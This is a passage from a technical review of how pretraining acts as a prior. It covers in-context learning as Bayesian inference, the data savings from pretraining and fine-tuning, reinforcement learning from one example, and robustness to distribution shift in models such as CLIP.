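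Hollmann and colleagues expected tree-based methods to do better than the 2025 version of TabPFN on larger datasets and on numerical targets that jump abruptly. On a dataset of 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to make a single prediction, about a thousand times as long as CatBoost.

Later versions have removed some of these limits. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version that accepts a million rows and 6,000 columns, while the original accepted 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, reports that its newest models rank first of 89 methods on TabArena, a general benchmark for tables. It adjusted the synthetic prior to include more tables with many columns, with categories that take many values, and with rows that belong to groups. Even so, tuned conventional neural networks remain ahead on very large tables and on tests where the new rows come from a later period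 or an unseen group, such as a new hospital. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the previous version, TabPFN-3, scored slightly higher than XGBoost on three small medical datasets but lower on two collections of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819 and 0.759 against 0.792). A good prior helps less when there are many rows, because the data can make up for a weak one.

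### A prompt as evidence about a document

Nobody chose the prior of a language model. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that it comes from the structure of documents. Each document has a hidden "concept" that runs through it. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out the concept from the words so far. (In principle a concept could also be the kind of person writing, and some researchers treat personas as hypotheses in this sense.)

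Suppose a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". The examples make it probable that the concept is the one that links names to nationalities, and the model continues with "Polish". In symbols, the probability of an output is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts. This would explain how GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a few examples although nobody had trained it to do so.

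Prompts, however, don't look like pretraining documents. A biography wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each jump between examples is misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still settles on the right concept as the number of examples grows, if the words within each example carry more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. Longer examples therefore help. The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly, that the concept occurred in pretraining, and that each concept is a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between unseen states and produces a word at each.

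They also trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents, totalling about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, as the theory predicts. In-context learning failed when all the documents shared one concept, and when the transitions between words were random. It also failed on prompts from concepts absent from pretraining, much as the two-coin network fails on a 70% coin.

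The architecture still mattered. A Transformer with 16 layers and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had almost the same loss on new documents (1.33 and 1.35), but the Transformer answered 85% of the prompts correctly and the LSTM 96%. This may be because an LSTM works more like the process that generated the documents. Two networks can fit the same pretraining data about equally well but update differently on a prompt.

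### When a network stops recalling tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether in-context learning is limited to recognising tasks from the pretraining data. Each task was defined by eight hidden coefficients. The prompt gave up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and their sum weighted by those coefficients, plus noise, and the network had to predict the next sum. The researchers fixed the number of tasks in pretraining but generated new examples of them throughout.

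They compared the network with two ideal predictors. The recalling predictor considers only the lists of coefficients from pretraining and averages them, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt. This is the exact Bayesian answer for the pretraining data. The general predictor, ridge regression, is the exact Bayesian answer if any list of coefficients can occur, with smaller coefficients more likely. The recalling predictor's prior is like the one with two kinds of coin, and ridge regression's is like the one that covers every coin.

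With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the recalling predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression. The switch became clear when Raventós and colleagues gave the network more examples of the same tasks. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra examples moved it towards the recalling predictor. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, they moved it towards ridge regression, and it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression did.

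This is surprising because the recalling predictor would have given a lower pretraining loss. Above the threshold, the network is a worse Bayesian learner for its pretraining data, and this lets it solve new tasks. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the pretraining tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning.

The number of tasks required grew moderately with the difficulty of the problem, from about 2¹⁴ for eight coefficients to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, although the range of possible tasks grows exponentially. A smaller network switched with fewer tasks, between 2¹¹ and 2¹². A penalty on large weights also lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced accuracy.

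Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) offer a higher-level Bayesian explanation in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained Transformers on three kinds of task: coefficient problems like those above, estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn, and classification. In all three, the networks behaved like a recalling predictor, a general predictor or a mixture of the two. Wurgaft and colleagues treat the two predictors as rival hypotheses and training as updating their probabilities. The recalling predictor fits the pretraining data better, but it is more complex because the network has to store every task. Networks start with a bias towards simple solutions, like the one Mingard and colleagues measured, so the general predictor has the higher prior probability. The recalling predictor's better fit counts for more as training continues.

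This explains why networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks at first solve new tasks and later lose the ability. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, which has three adjustable constants, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, including under conditions not used to set the constants. It also implies that the time until a network loses the ability grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The networks above Raventós and colleagues' threshold might therefore have returned to recalling after much longer training, although Raventós and colleagues saw no sign of this when they trained small networks for four times as long.

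The pretraining data and the network's bias towards simple solutions thus act as separate priors. The simplicity bias helps determine how closely the network keeps to the tasks in its pretraining data, as opposed to generalising to new ones. It is hard to say how closely a language model does this, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of web text. The experiments suggest that adding more text of the same kind can make a model worse at new tasks if the text contains too few kinds of task.

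### Testing large models with coin flips

The prior of a large language model is unknown, so researchers test for properties that a Bayesian learner should have whatever its prior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests the martingale property, which every Bayesian learner has if it treats the order of the examples as irrelevant. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a coin and predicts the probability that the next flip is heads. If the model then invents 25 more flips and predicts the one after those, its prediction should stay the same on average over many repetitions, because the invented flips contain no new information about the coin.

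Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. Most models passed with 25 simulated coin flips, though GPT-4 did not, and more failed with 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. As the number of flips grew, uncertainty shrank more slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than it would in a Bayesian learner. GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

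Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but their results rule out only a learner that treats order as irrelevant. A Bayesian learner whose prior allowed the coin to change during the series could fail the same test, and order matters in nearly all the text that language models learn from. The failure is still a problem for anyone who uses a model to fill in data for missing patients in a medical trial, where order should not matter.

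Flip sequences in a later study, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), suggest that models do allow for change. Every model tested favoured heads before it had seen any flips. Base models that were told in words that a coin was biased mostly still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Three example flips improved the predictions considerably, but even 100 did not make them fully match the coin. Larger models were no better at using the examples.

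Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin's bias from 75% heads to 25% after 50 flips. A Bayesian rule that counted all the flips equally did not match the models' predictions, but one that multiplied the old counts by a number slightly below 1 before adding each new flip matched them much better, in some cases almost perfectly. If that number were 0.9, the total count could never exceed 10, and the learner would rely mainly on the last ten or so flips. Discounting old flips is reasonable for a learner that expects the coin to change. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating. The close match is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they fitted the discount to each model's answers, and a flexible enough choice of prior and discount can make many learners look Bayesian.

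*BayesBench* (2026) showed models 100 coin flips, one per conversation turn, and compared their predictions with (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), the Bayesian probability of heads under a uniform prior over the coin's bias. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. The prompt's wording may explain part of this overconfidence. It asked for a prediction of the next flip, and the best single guess is always the side that has come up more often, so a model can give that answer a high probability without treating the coin as almost certain to land that way.

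The Bayesian reading is therefore more reliable as a description of what matters than as an exact calculation. Large models have biases before the first example, and the examples shift them. How quickly they shift depends on the model, the prompt format and probably post-training, which Falck and colleagues suggest as a reason why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 in the coin experiments. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that pretraining fixes the balance between prior and evidence, and that users cannot directly adjust it.

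### An explicit prior for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning offers more control. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the pretrained weights only as a starting point, and nothing in the loss pulls the weights back if training moves them far away. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, turned pretraining into a prior that stays in force throughout. They described the good solutions to the pretraining task by a bell-shaped distribution over the weights and added it to the loss of the new task:

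loss(w) = error on the new task − log P(w)

Here P(w) is high for weights that also work well on the pretraining task. The distribution is wide in directions where the pretraining loss hardly changes and narrow where it rises steeply. If its variance is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a step of 0.5 adds 0.125 to the loss in the first and 12.5 in the second. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the direction of a weight change matters as well as its size.

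Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues report that the prior improved performance on new tasks and reduced the number of examples needed. It helped when they trained a single network in the usual way, with almost no extra computation, and it helped more when they averaged the predictions of many weight settings, weighted by posterior probability, as a Bayesian learner would. Ordinary fine-tuning was sometimes so badly calibrated (its stated probabilities did not match how often it was right) that it gave the correct answers a lower probability than a Bayesian network trained from scratch did.

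Language models can draw different conclusions from the same facts depending on whether they receive them in the prompt or through fine-tuning, whereas an exact Bayesian learner would draw the same conclusions either way. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models invented facts by one route or the other, then asked questions that required a further inference. Some questions reversed a relation, such as asking who a teacher's pupil is after the model has learned who the pupil's teacher is. Others required combining two statements. Models generally made these inferences more flexibly when the facts were in the prompt, although fine-tuned models could handle some reversals when the facts were part of a larger body of connected knowledge.

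Lampinen and colleagues narrowed the gap between how models generalise from a prompt and from fine-tuning by having a model draw inferences from the facts in a prompt and adding those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Because of this gap, a model's answers when given a few examples in a prompt don't reliably predict how it will behave after fine-tuning on them.

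## How pretraining cuts the task data needed, and when it stops helping

If we treat pretraining as a prior, we can calculate how much task data it saves. Suppose a task could follow any of 1,024 rules, all equally likely. An example with a yes/no label can at best halve the number of rules that still fit, and each halving provides one bit of information. Getting from 1,024 rules to one takes ten halvings, so identifying the right rule takes 10 bits. More generally, identifying a rule with prior probability P takes log₂(1/P) bits. If pretraining gives the right rule a probability of 1/8, identifying it takes only 3 bits.

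The same quantity appears, as log 1/P(h), in the bound that Wilson cites. Ignoring the small term for the confidence level, a rule that takes 3 bits needs 30% as many examples as one that takes 10 bits to get the same guarantee. Real tasks need more examples than the bit count implies, because most examples carry less than one bit. If all the likely rules give an input the same label, seeing that label doesn't help choose between them. This is why a few disambiguating sentences had more effect in Warstadt and colleagues' tasks than thousands of ambiguous ones.

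The probabilities in a prior add up to 1, so making some rules more likely makes others less likely. If pretraining gives the right rule a probability of one in a million, picking it out takes about 20 bits of information, twice as many as without pretraining. The reuse penalty in the diagonal network has a similar effect because it discourages the use of features that pretraining neglected.

The 7 bits saved on the task had to be learned from the pretraining data, a dataset usually far larger than the task's. Developers accept this because one pretraining run serves many tasks, but the supply of text is limited. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year while the amount of web text grows by 3%. They found that models learned more from a fixed 200 million tokens with a much stronger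 penalty on large weights, and that averaging the predictions of separately trained models also helped. The standard method would have needed 3.75 times as much text to match their best group of five models.

### Savings on labelled examples

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, measured how much labelled data pretraining saves for several kinds of text. They pretrained a small language model on 103 million words of Wikipedia, trained it further to predict the next word in text from the new task, and then trained it to classify that text. With 100 labelled film reviews, it made as few errors as a network trained from scratch on 1,000. With 100 labelled news articles, it matched a network trained from scratch on 2,000. When the model was also trained on unlabelled text, 100 labelled examples were enough to match a network trained from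 scratch on 10,000 labelled reviews (using 50,000 unlabelled reviews) or 5,000 labelled articles (using 100,000 unlabelled articles).

Pretraining helped less on tasks with more labelled data. It cut the error from 10.67% to 5.69% on a set of 5,500 questions, from 5.63% to 5.00% on 25,000 film reviews, and only from 5.52% to 5.38% on 120,000 news articles. The three tasks also differ in other ways, so dataset size may not be the only reason.

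The saving also depended on how Howard and Ruder fine-tuned the network. When they trained all the layers at once in the usual way, the error on film reviews was lowest after one pass through the data and then rose, as the network lost what it had learned from Wikipedia. They got better results by training only the top layer at first, then adding one layer at a time, and by giving lower layers smaller training steps. These changes, together with a different schedule of step sizes, cut the error from 6.87% to 5.00%.

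In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, using prompting alone. Given a few examples in the prompt, larger models performed much better than smaller ones, and GPT-3 rivalled the best fine-tuned systems on some tasks but struggled on others.

A prompt can also reduce the number of labelled examples needed for fine-tuning. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) fine-tuned a large RoBERTa model in two ways. The usual way adds a new output layer that chooses between the classes. The other turns each example into text with a blank, such as a passage and a question followed by a gap for "yes" or "no", and trains the model to fill the blank. They trained each version four times at each data size, from 10 examples to the full dataset, for a total of 1,892 runs. For each accuracy that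 both versions reached, they compared how many examples each version needed, then averaged the differences.

The table gives the average number of examples that the prompt saved. In the last column, random first names replaced the words "yes" and "no", so the model could not guess what the names meant without training.

| Task | Saved by the prompt | Saved with random names as answers |
|---|---|---|
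| MNLI (does one sentence entail another?) | 3,506 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 752 | 453 |
| RTE (entailment, with far fewer examples) | 282 | −122 |
| CB (entailment, 250 examples) | 90 | 12 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | −424 | −70 |

Both versions started from the same pretrained weights, so the difference shows how much information about a task a prompt can give a pretrained network. On the small entailment tasks, the meaning of the answer words accounted for most or all of the saving. On MNLI, nearly all of the saving remained when random names replaced the answer words, perhaps because the prompted model kept its pretrained output layer while the other had to train a new one. Different wordings of the same prompt rarely affected results more than random variation between runs. The saving of about 3,500 examples on MNLI is small compared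 with the dataset's 393,000, so it matters mainly to people who have few labelled examples.

### A formula for the saving

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of task data. The task was predicting Python code. Some of their Transformers started from random weights, while others had first trained on 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia. For each pretrained model, they calculated how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. For a model with 40 million weights, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the extra data came to about 1,000 times that amount.

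When Python was scarce, the results closely followed the formula

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

where D_T is the extra Python that pretraining was worth, D_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, both in characters, and N is the number of weights. With ten times as much Python, D_T grows by a factor of only 10^0.18, or about 1.5. It is then worth 6.6 times less for each character of real Python, so the advantage shrinks quickly as task data grow. Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by 2.4, about the same as using a hundred times as much Python. Models trained from scratch on a small, fixed amount of Python stopped improving as they got larger, but pretrained ones kept improving.

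Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from Python already in the pretraining text. They calculated that, to explain the whole benefit, about 0.3% of the text would have to be Python, and adding another 0.3% would then double the effective data. Adding it raised the effective data 4.5 times, so most of the benefit must have come from text that was not Python. Replacing half of the text with code in other programming languages increased the benefit about tenfold when there was almost no Python to fine-tune on, which they considered modest given how similar the languages are.

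They also used the formula to estimate why GPT-3 learns from so few examples. With almost no Python, a model of its size should do as well as one trained from scratch on 370 million characters, and 300 characters of examples should multiply that by 2.8. They therefore found it unsurprising that a few examples in the prompt had raised GPT-3's scores by 10 to 15 points on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks. The estimate is speculative because it extends the formula to a model 100 times larger and 100,000 times less data than they had tested. It also relies on examples in a prompt working like fine-tuning data, but Lampinen and colleagues later found that models generalise differently from the two.

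### Reinforcement learning from one example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on a single problem. At each training step the model tried the problem 1,024 times and earned a reward for each correct final answer. Training on one geometry problem raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same accuracy as training on 1,209 problems. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the larger set. Most of the other problems they tried raised MATH500 accuracy by about 30 points when used alone.

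Training on one problem probably draws out skills the model already has and teaches it very little. Such training can involve two million attempts, but every reward depends on the same short answer, which contains far too little information to specify how to do algebra or geometry. Nearly all of that knowledge must have come from pretraining.

Wang and colleagues' experiments also support this. One of their most effective training problems asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Before training on this problem, the model answered 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, in 58% of its attempts. Training on the dataset's slightly wrong answer, 12.8, still raised its accuracy on MATH500 to 72.8%.

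Much of the gain came from better formatting. The benchmark's scoring program looks for a final answer in a marked box, and only 60% of the base model's responses to MATH500 contained one. Many responses repeated the same text until they reached the length limit. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer in the right format, correct or not, accuracy rose to 65.4%, a gain four-fifths as large as the one from training on the sail problem. Training the model only to vary its output, with no reward, raised accuracy to 63.4% after 20 steps.

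Prompting could draw out much of the same ability. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem in the prompt with a solution the model had written, the 1.5-billion-weight model scored 59.0% on MATH500 without any further training. The prompt raised a 7-billion-weight version from 51.0% to 75.4%, and reinforcement learning on the same problem gave only a slightly higher score, 79.2%.

Formatting does not explain all of the improvement, because accuracy on some benchmarks kept rising after nearly all the responses had the right format, and long after the model could solve its one training problem every time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability to reason was already in the base model and that a little training brings it out. Their method reduces the data needed but not the computation. It also did less for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training. Training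 on the sail problem alone raised its score from 40.8% to 45.8%, although training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2%.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved answers in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one, and training on a single problem beat training on larger datasets. A mathematics problem contains no biology for the model to learn, so such results show how much pretraining has already supplied. They don't show that a model could learn an unfamiliar subject from one example.

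### When training from scratch catches up

The Bayesian account also implies that a prior matters less as data accumulate, so training from scratch should eventually match pretraining. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested this in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* using COCO, a collection of 118,000 photographs with the objects marked and named by people. They trained networks to find the objects, starting from either random weights or weights pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows the average precision, a score from 0 to 100, for different numbers of training images.

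| Training images | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Training from scratch took longer. With all the images, the pretrained network scored 40.3 after 180,000 steps, while the network trained from scratch scored 36.8 and caught up after 540,000 steps. He and colleagues attribute this to simple features, such as edges and textures, that the pretrained network already has and the other must learn. Including the computation spent on ImageNet, the two approaches used roughly the same amount.

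They also argue that ImageNet is poorly suited to this task because its labels name the main object in a picture but do not give its position. On a stricter measure, which counts a detection only if its box fits the object closely, networks trained from scratch did about a point better than pretrained ones. Networks trained from scratch also caught up sooner at locating people's joints, which requires even more precision.

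With only 1,000 training images, the pretrained network and the one trained from scratch fitted the training data equally well, but the one trained from scratch did much worse on new images. Pretraining therefore helped in this case by giving the network a better inductive bias, not by making optimisation easier. Tuning the settings of the network trained from scratch raised its score to 5.4, still far below the pretrained network's 9.9.

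Training from scratch also failed to catch up on PASCAL VOC, another collection of photographs, although it has 15,000 training images. The pretrained network scored 82.7 and the one trained from scratch scored 77.6. He et al. suspect that VOC has too few marked objects. It has about 2.3 per image, or roughly 35,000 in total, compared with 7 per image in COCO. In COCO, training from scratch failed with about 25,000 objects and succeeded with about 70,000, which fits this explanation, although VOC also has fewer categories.

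Pretraining can do lasting harm when task data are abundant. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiments, the smallest models did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained, once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Even 10 to 100 times the data a small model could use did not close the gap. The researchers call this ossification and suggest that pretraining had fixed the weights in a pattern that later training could not easily change. A Bayesian learner would recover with enough data, so the harm probably comes from gradient descent, which may not escape a poor start, as Erhan and colleagues suggested. Hernandez and colleagues did not test whether better training settings would fix it, and they note that large models may behave differently.

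### When better pretraining stops helping

A network can keep getting better at its pretraining task without getting better at others. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) collected results from more than 4,800 image networks that various researchers had trained for other purposes. The networks had between 10 million and 10 billion weights and had learned to classify either 14 million or 303 million labelled images. To test a network on a new task, researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier on its output, using as few as one image per class.

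As accuracy on the pretraining task rose, accuracy on a new task usually rose too, then levelled off well below 100%. On several tasks it stopped improving altogether. The accuracy at which it levelled off depended on which images the networks were pretrained on, so errors in the new task's labels cannot fully explain the plateau. An earlier study found a straight-line relationship between the two accuracies after rescaling them, but Abnar and colleagues suspect that study covered too narrow a range of accuracies to show the curve.

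Abnar and colleagues link the levelling-off to the network's higher layers, whose features may be less useful for a new task. This fits Yosinski and colleagues' finding that higher layers specialise in the first task. When Abnar and colleagues changed the last layer's learning rate or its penalty on large weights during pretraining, more of the useful information ended up in the layers below, and accuracy fell on the pretraining task but rose on related new tasks. Two networks that are equally good at the pretraining task can therefore differ a lot on a new one, and the best network for one new task may do badly on another.

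Some language models show a similar limit. *UltraBERT* (2026) examines encoders with 150 million and 1.3 billion weights, which learn by filling in hidden words as BERT does. Beyond a certain amount of pretraining text, adding more no longer raised their scores after fine-tuning, and a lower pretraining loss did not reliably lead to better scores. Decoders, which predict the next word as GPT-3 does, generally keep improving with more text, but fine-tuning can reverse some of that improvement.

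Springer and colleagues found that OLMo-1B did worse after instruction tuning if it had been pretrained for longer, which they call "catastrophic overtraining". The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was no better than one pretrained on half as many. When they instead fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining still improved its answers but made it lose more of its other skills.

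They argue that longer pretraining makes the weights more fragile. They pretrained small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights. The noise did more damage to models that had pretrained for longer, so the loss after adding noise first fell with more pretraining and then rose. The loss after fine-tuning followed the same pattern, and with larger fine-tuning steps it began to rise after less pretraining. Smaller steps preserved more of the model's old skills but sometimes left it worse at the new task.

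A simple linear network shows how this can happen. Such a network learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ², but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise in its weights. If the noise in each weight has variance γ² and the task has d inputs, this extra sensitivity raises the loss by about 2dγ²σ. Learning the feature therefore raises the loss overall if σ is below 2dγ². If 2dγ² is 2, for example, learning a feature of strength 5 lowers the loss by 25 and raises it by 10, while learning a feature of strength 1 lowers it by 1 and raises it by 2. Late in pretraining only weak features are left to learn, so further training makes the network worse once the noise is added.

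There is limited evidence that longer pretraining makes larger models harder to fine-tune. The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one pretraining run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the effect of longer pretraining is hard to separate from the effect of a lower learning rate. The experiments that separated the two used models with at most 90 million weights. Springer and colleagues did not see the problem in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That fits Chen and colleagues' finding that larger models tolerate more noise, but this model had also seen only about 430 tokens per weight, while the problem in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. Llama-3-8B, which Meta pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, had about 1,900 tokens per weight, so if that ratio is what matters, some widely used models may be close to the point where more pretraining makes them harder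 to fine-tune.

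## Behaviour on data unlike the task's training data

Most experiments on data efficiency test a network on new examples from the same source as its training data. In use, a network often receives inputs that differ systematically from that data, which is called distribution shift. For example, a tumour detector trained on one hospital's slides may do badly on another's. Pretraining can help because it trains the network on a much wider range of inputs. How much it helps depends on the kind of shift, what the pretraining data contained and how developers fine-tune the network.

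### Two kinds of shift

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) defines an out-of-support shift as one in which some of the new inputs could not reasonably have come from the training source. A network trained to tell cats from dogs in daytime photographs faces such a shift when it is given photographs taken at night. It has to extrapolate, because no training example showed how lighting should affect the answer.

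In an in-support shift, every new input could have come from the training source, but some inputs become more common and others rarer. Suppose 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. A network can then use the setting as a shortcut for telling cats from dogs, but if it does, it will do badly where most cats are outdoors. Because the training data included some outdoor cats, the failure comes from a bias in the data rather than a lack of relevant examples.

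### Effective robustness

Networks that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on shifted data too. A high score under shift may therefore mean only that the network is good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two with a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(accuracy on familiar data)

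The curve β, fitted to many ordinary models, predicts an ordinary model's accuracy under shift from its accuracy on familiar data.

Suppose model A scores 80% on familiar data and 75% under shift, while model B scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary models that score 80% on familiar data typically score 69% under shift, and those that score 90% typically score 80%, then A has an effective robustness of +6 points and B of −4. B is slightly more accurate than A under shift, but less accurate than expected from its accuracy on familiar data.

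Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. They focused mainly on natural shifts, which use unaltered images from a new source. One example is ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose creators closely followed ImageNet's original procedure. Among the 78 models without special robustness training, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and every model did worse on the new set.

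Most techniques designed to improve robustness helped little on natural shifts. Some worked well on synthetic shifts, made by adding blur or noise to existing images, but a model's effective robustness to these was only weakly correlated with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24). In one test, models trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points to small differences between neighbouring video frames. Their accuracy on those frames was still 8.5 points lower than that of comparable ordinary models, because the training had lowered their overall accuracy.

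Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and its effect was small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while two networks trained on a Google collection of 300 million images had 1.1 and −0.2. The gains could be much larger on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where the best model reached 29.1 points. The amount of data alone did not explain the gains. When Taori and colleagues trained on random subsets of ImageNet, down to 1/32 of its size, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change.

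### What made CLIP more robust

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, an image model with much greater effective robustness. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained together to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the one that matches best. This is called zero-shot classification because the model never trains on labelled examples of the task.

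Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, reported that zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural distribution shift by up to 75%. They reasoned that a model that had never trained on ImageNet could not have learned patterns that hold only in that dataset.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways that could explain its greater robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five of them: the number of training images, their source, the use of captions in training, the use of written prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss, which rewards the model for matching each image to its own caption and not to others.

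To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one network on the images and this text with CLIP's method, and another on the same images with class labels. The two had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Initialising the first network's text encoder with CLIP's raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

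They also ran a test on 15 million captioned Flickr images, a dataset on which CLIP-style training does produce robustness. They pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on 1.7 million of them, which they had labelled by searching the captions for class names. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

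Changing the prompts helped only where it also lowered accuracy, and other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet gave little or no effective robustness. Taori and colleagues' experiments had already made the number of images an unlikely cause. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the source of its training images. Captions mattered indirectly, because they let OpenAI use varied web images without having people label them. Fang and colleagues' models were much smaller and less accurate than OpenAI's, so their conclusion relies on the fitted trend holding over a wide range of accuracies.

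### Sketches in the training set

Varied training data could help because the network might learn features that also work on new kinds of image, or because the data might include images like those in the test. Web collections contain many sketches and paintings, so a sketch that is unlike the images in ImageNet may resemble some of those used to train CLIP.

A first check found little sign that test-like images were responsible for CLIP's robustness. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that models kept nearly all their robustness when trained without images that closely resembled the test images. But this method removes near-copies of particular test images and leaves many other sketches and paintings in the training data.

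In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove all renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, from the training data. They labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and used most of them to train a classifier that separates renditions from natural photographs. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of a 200-million-image version of LAION, or about 16 million images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They still made up at least 6.4% of the training set left by the earlier check.

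The researchers then trained one CLIP model on 57 million natural photographs and another on 57 million random LAION images. On test sets from which they had removed wrongly categorised images, the two models scored about the same on photographs (39.7% and 37.0%). On renditions, the model trained only on photographs scored 17.8% and the other 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised the 17.8% to 40.8%. The relative loss on renditions was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions.

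Mayilvahanan and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that web-scale training merely creates an illusion of generalisation to new domains. An accuracy of 17.8% is well above chance with hundreds of classes, and models that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. But more than half of CLIP's accuracy on renditions depended on having seen renditions in training. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also suggests that overlap between training and test data explains part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts, and reports that CLIP is not robust to synthetic ones.

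### Distortions that are rare on the web

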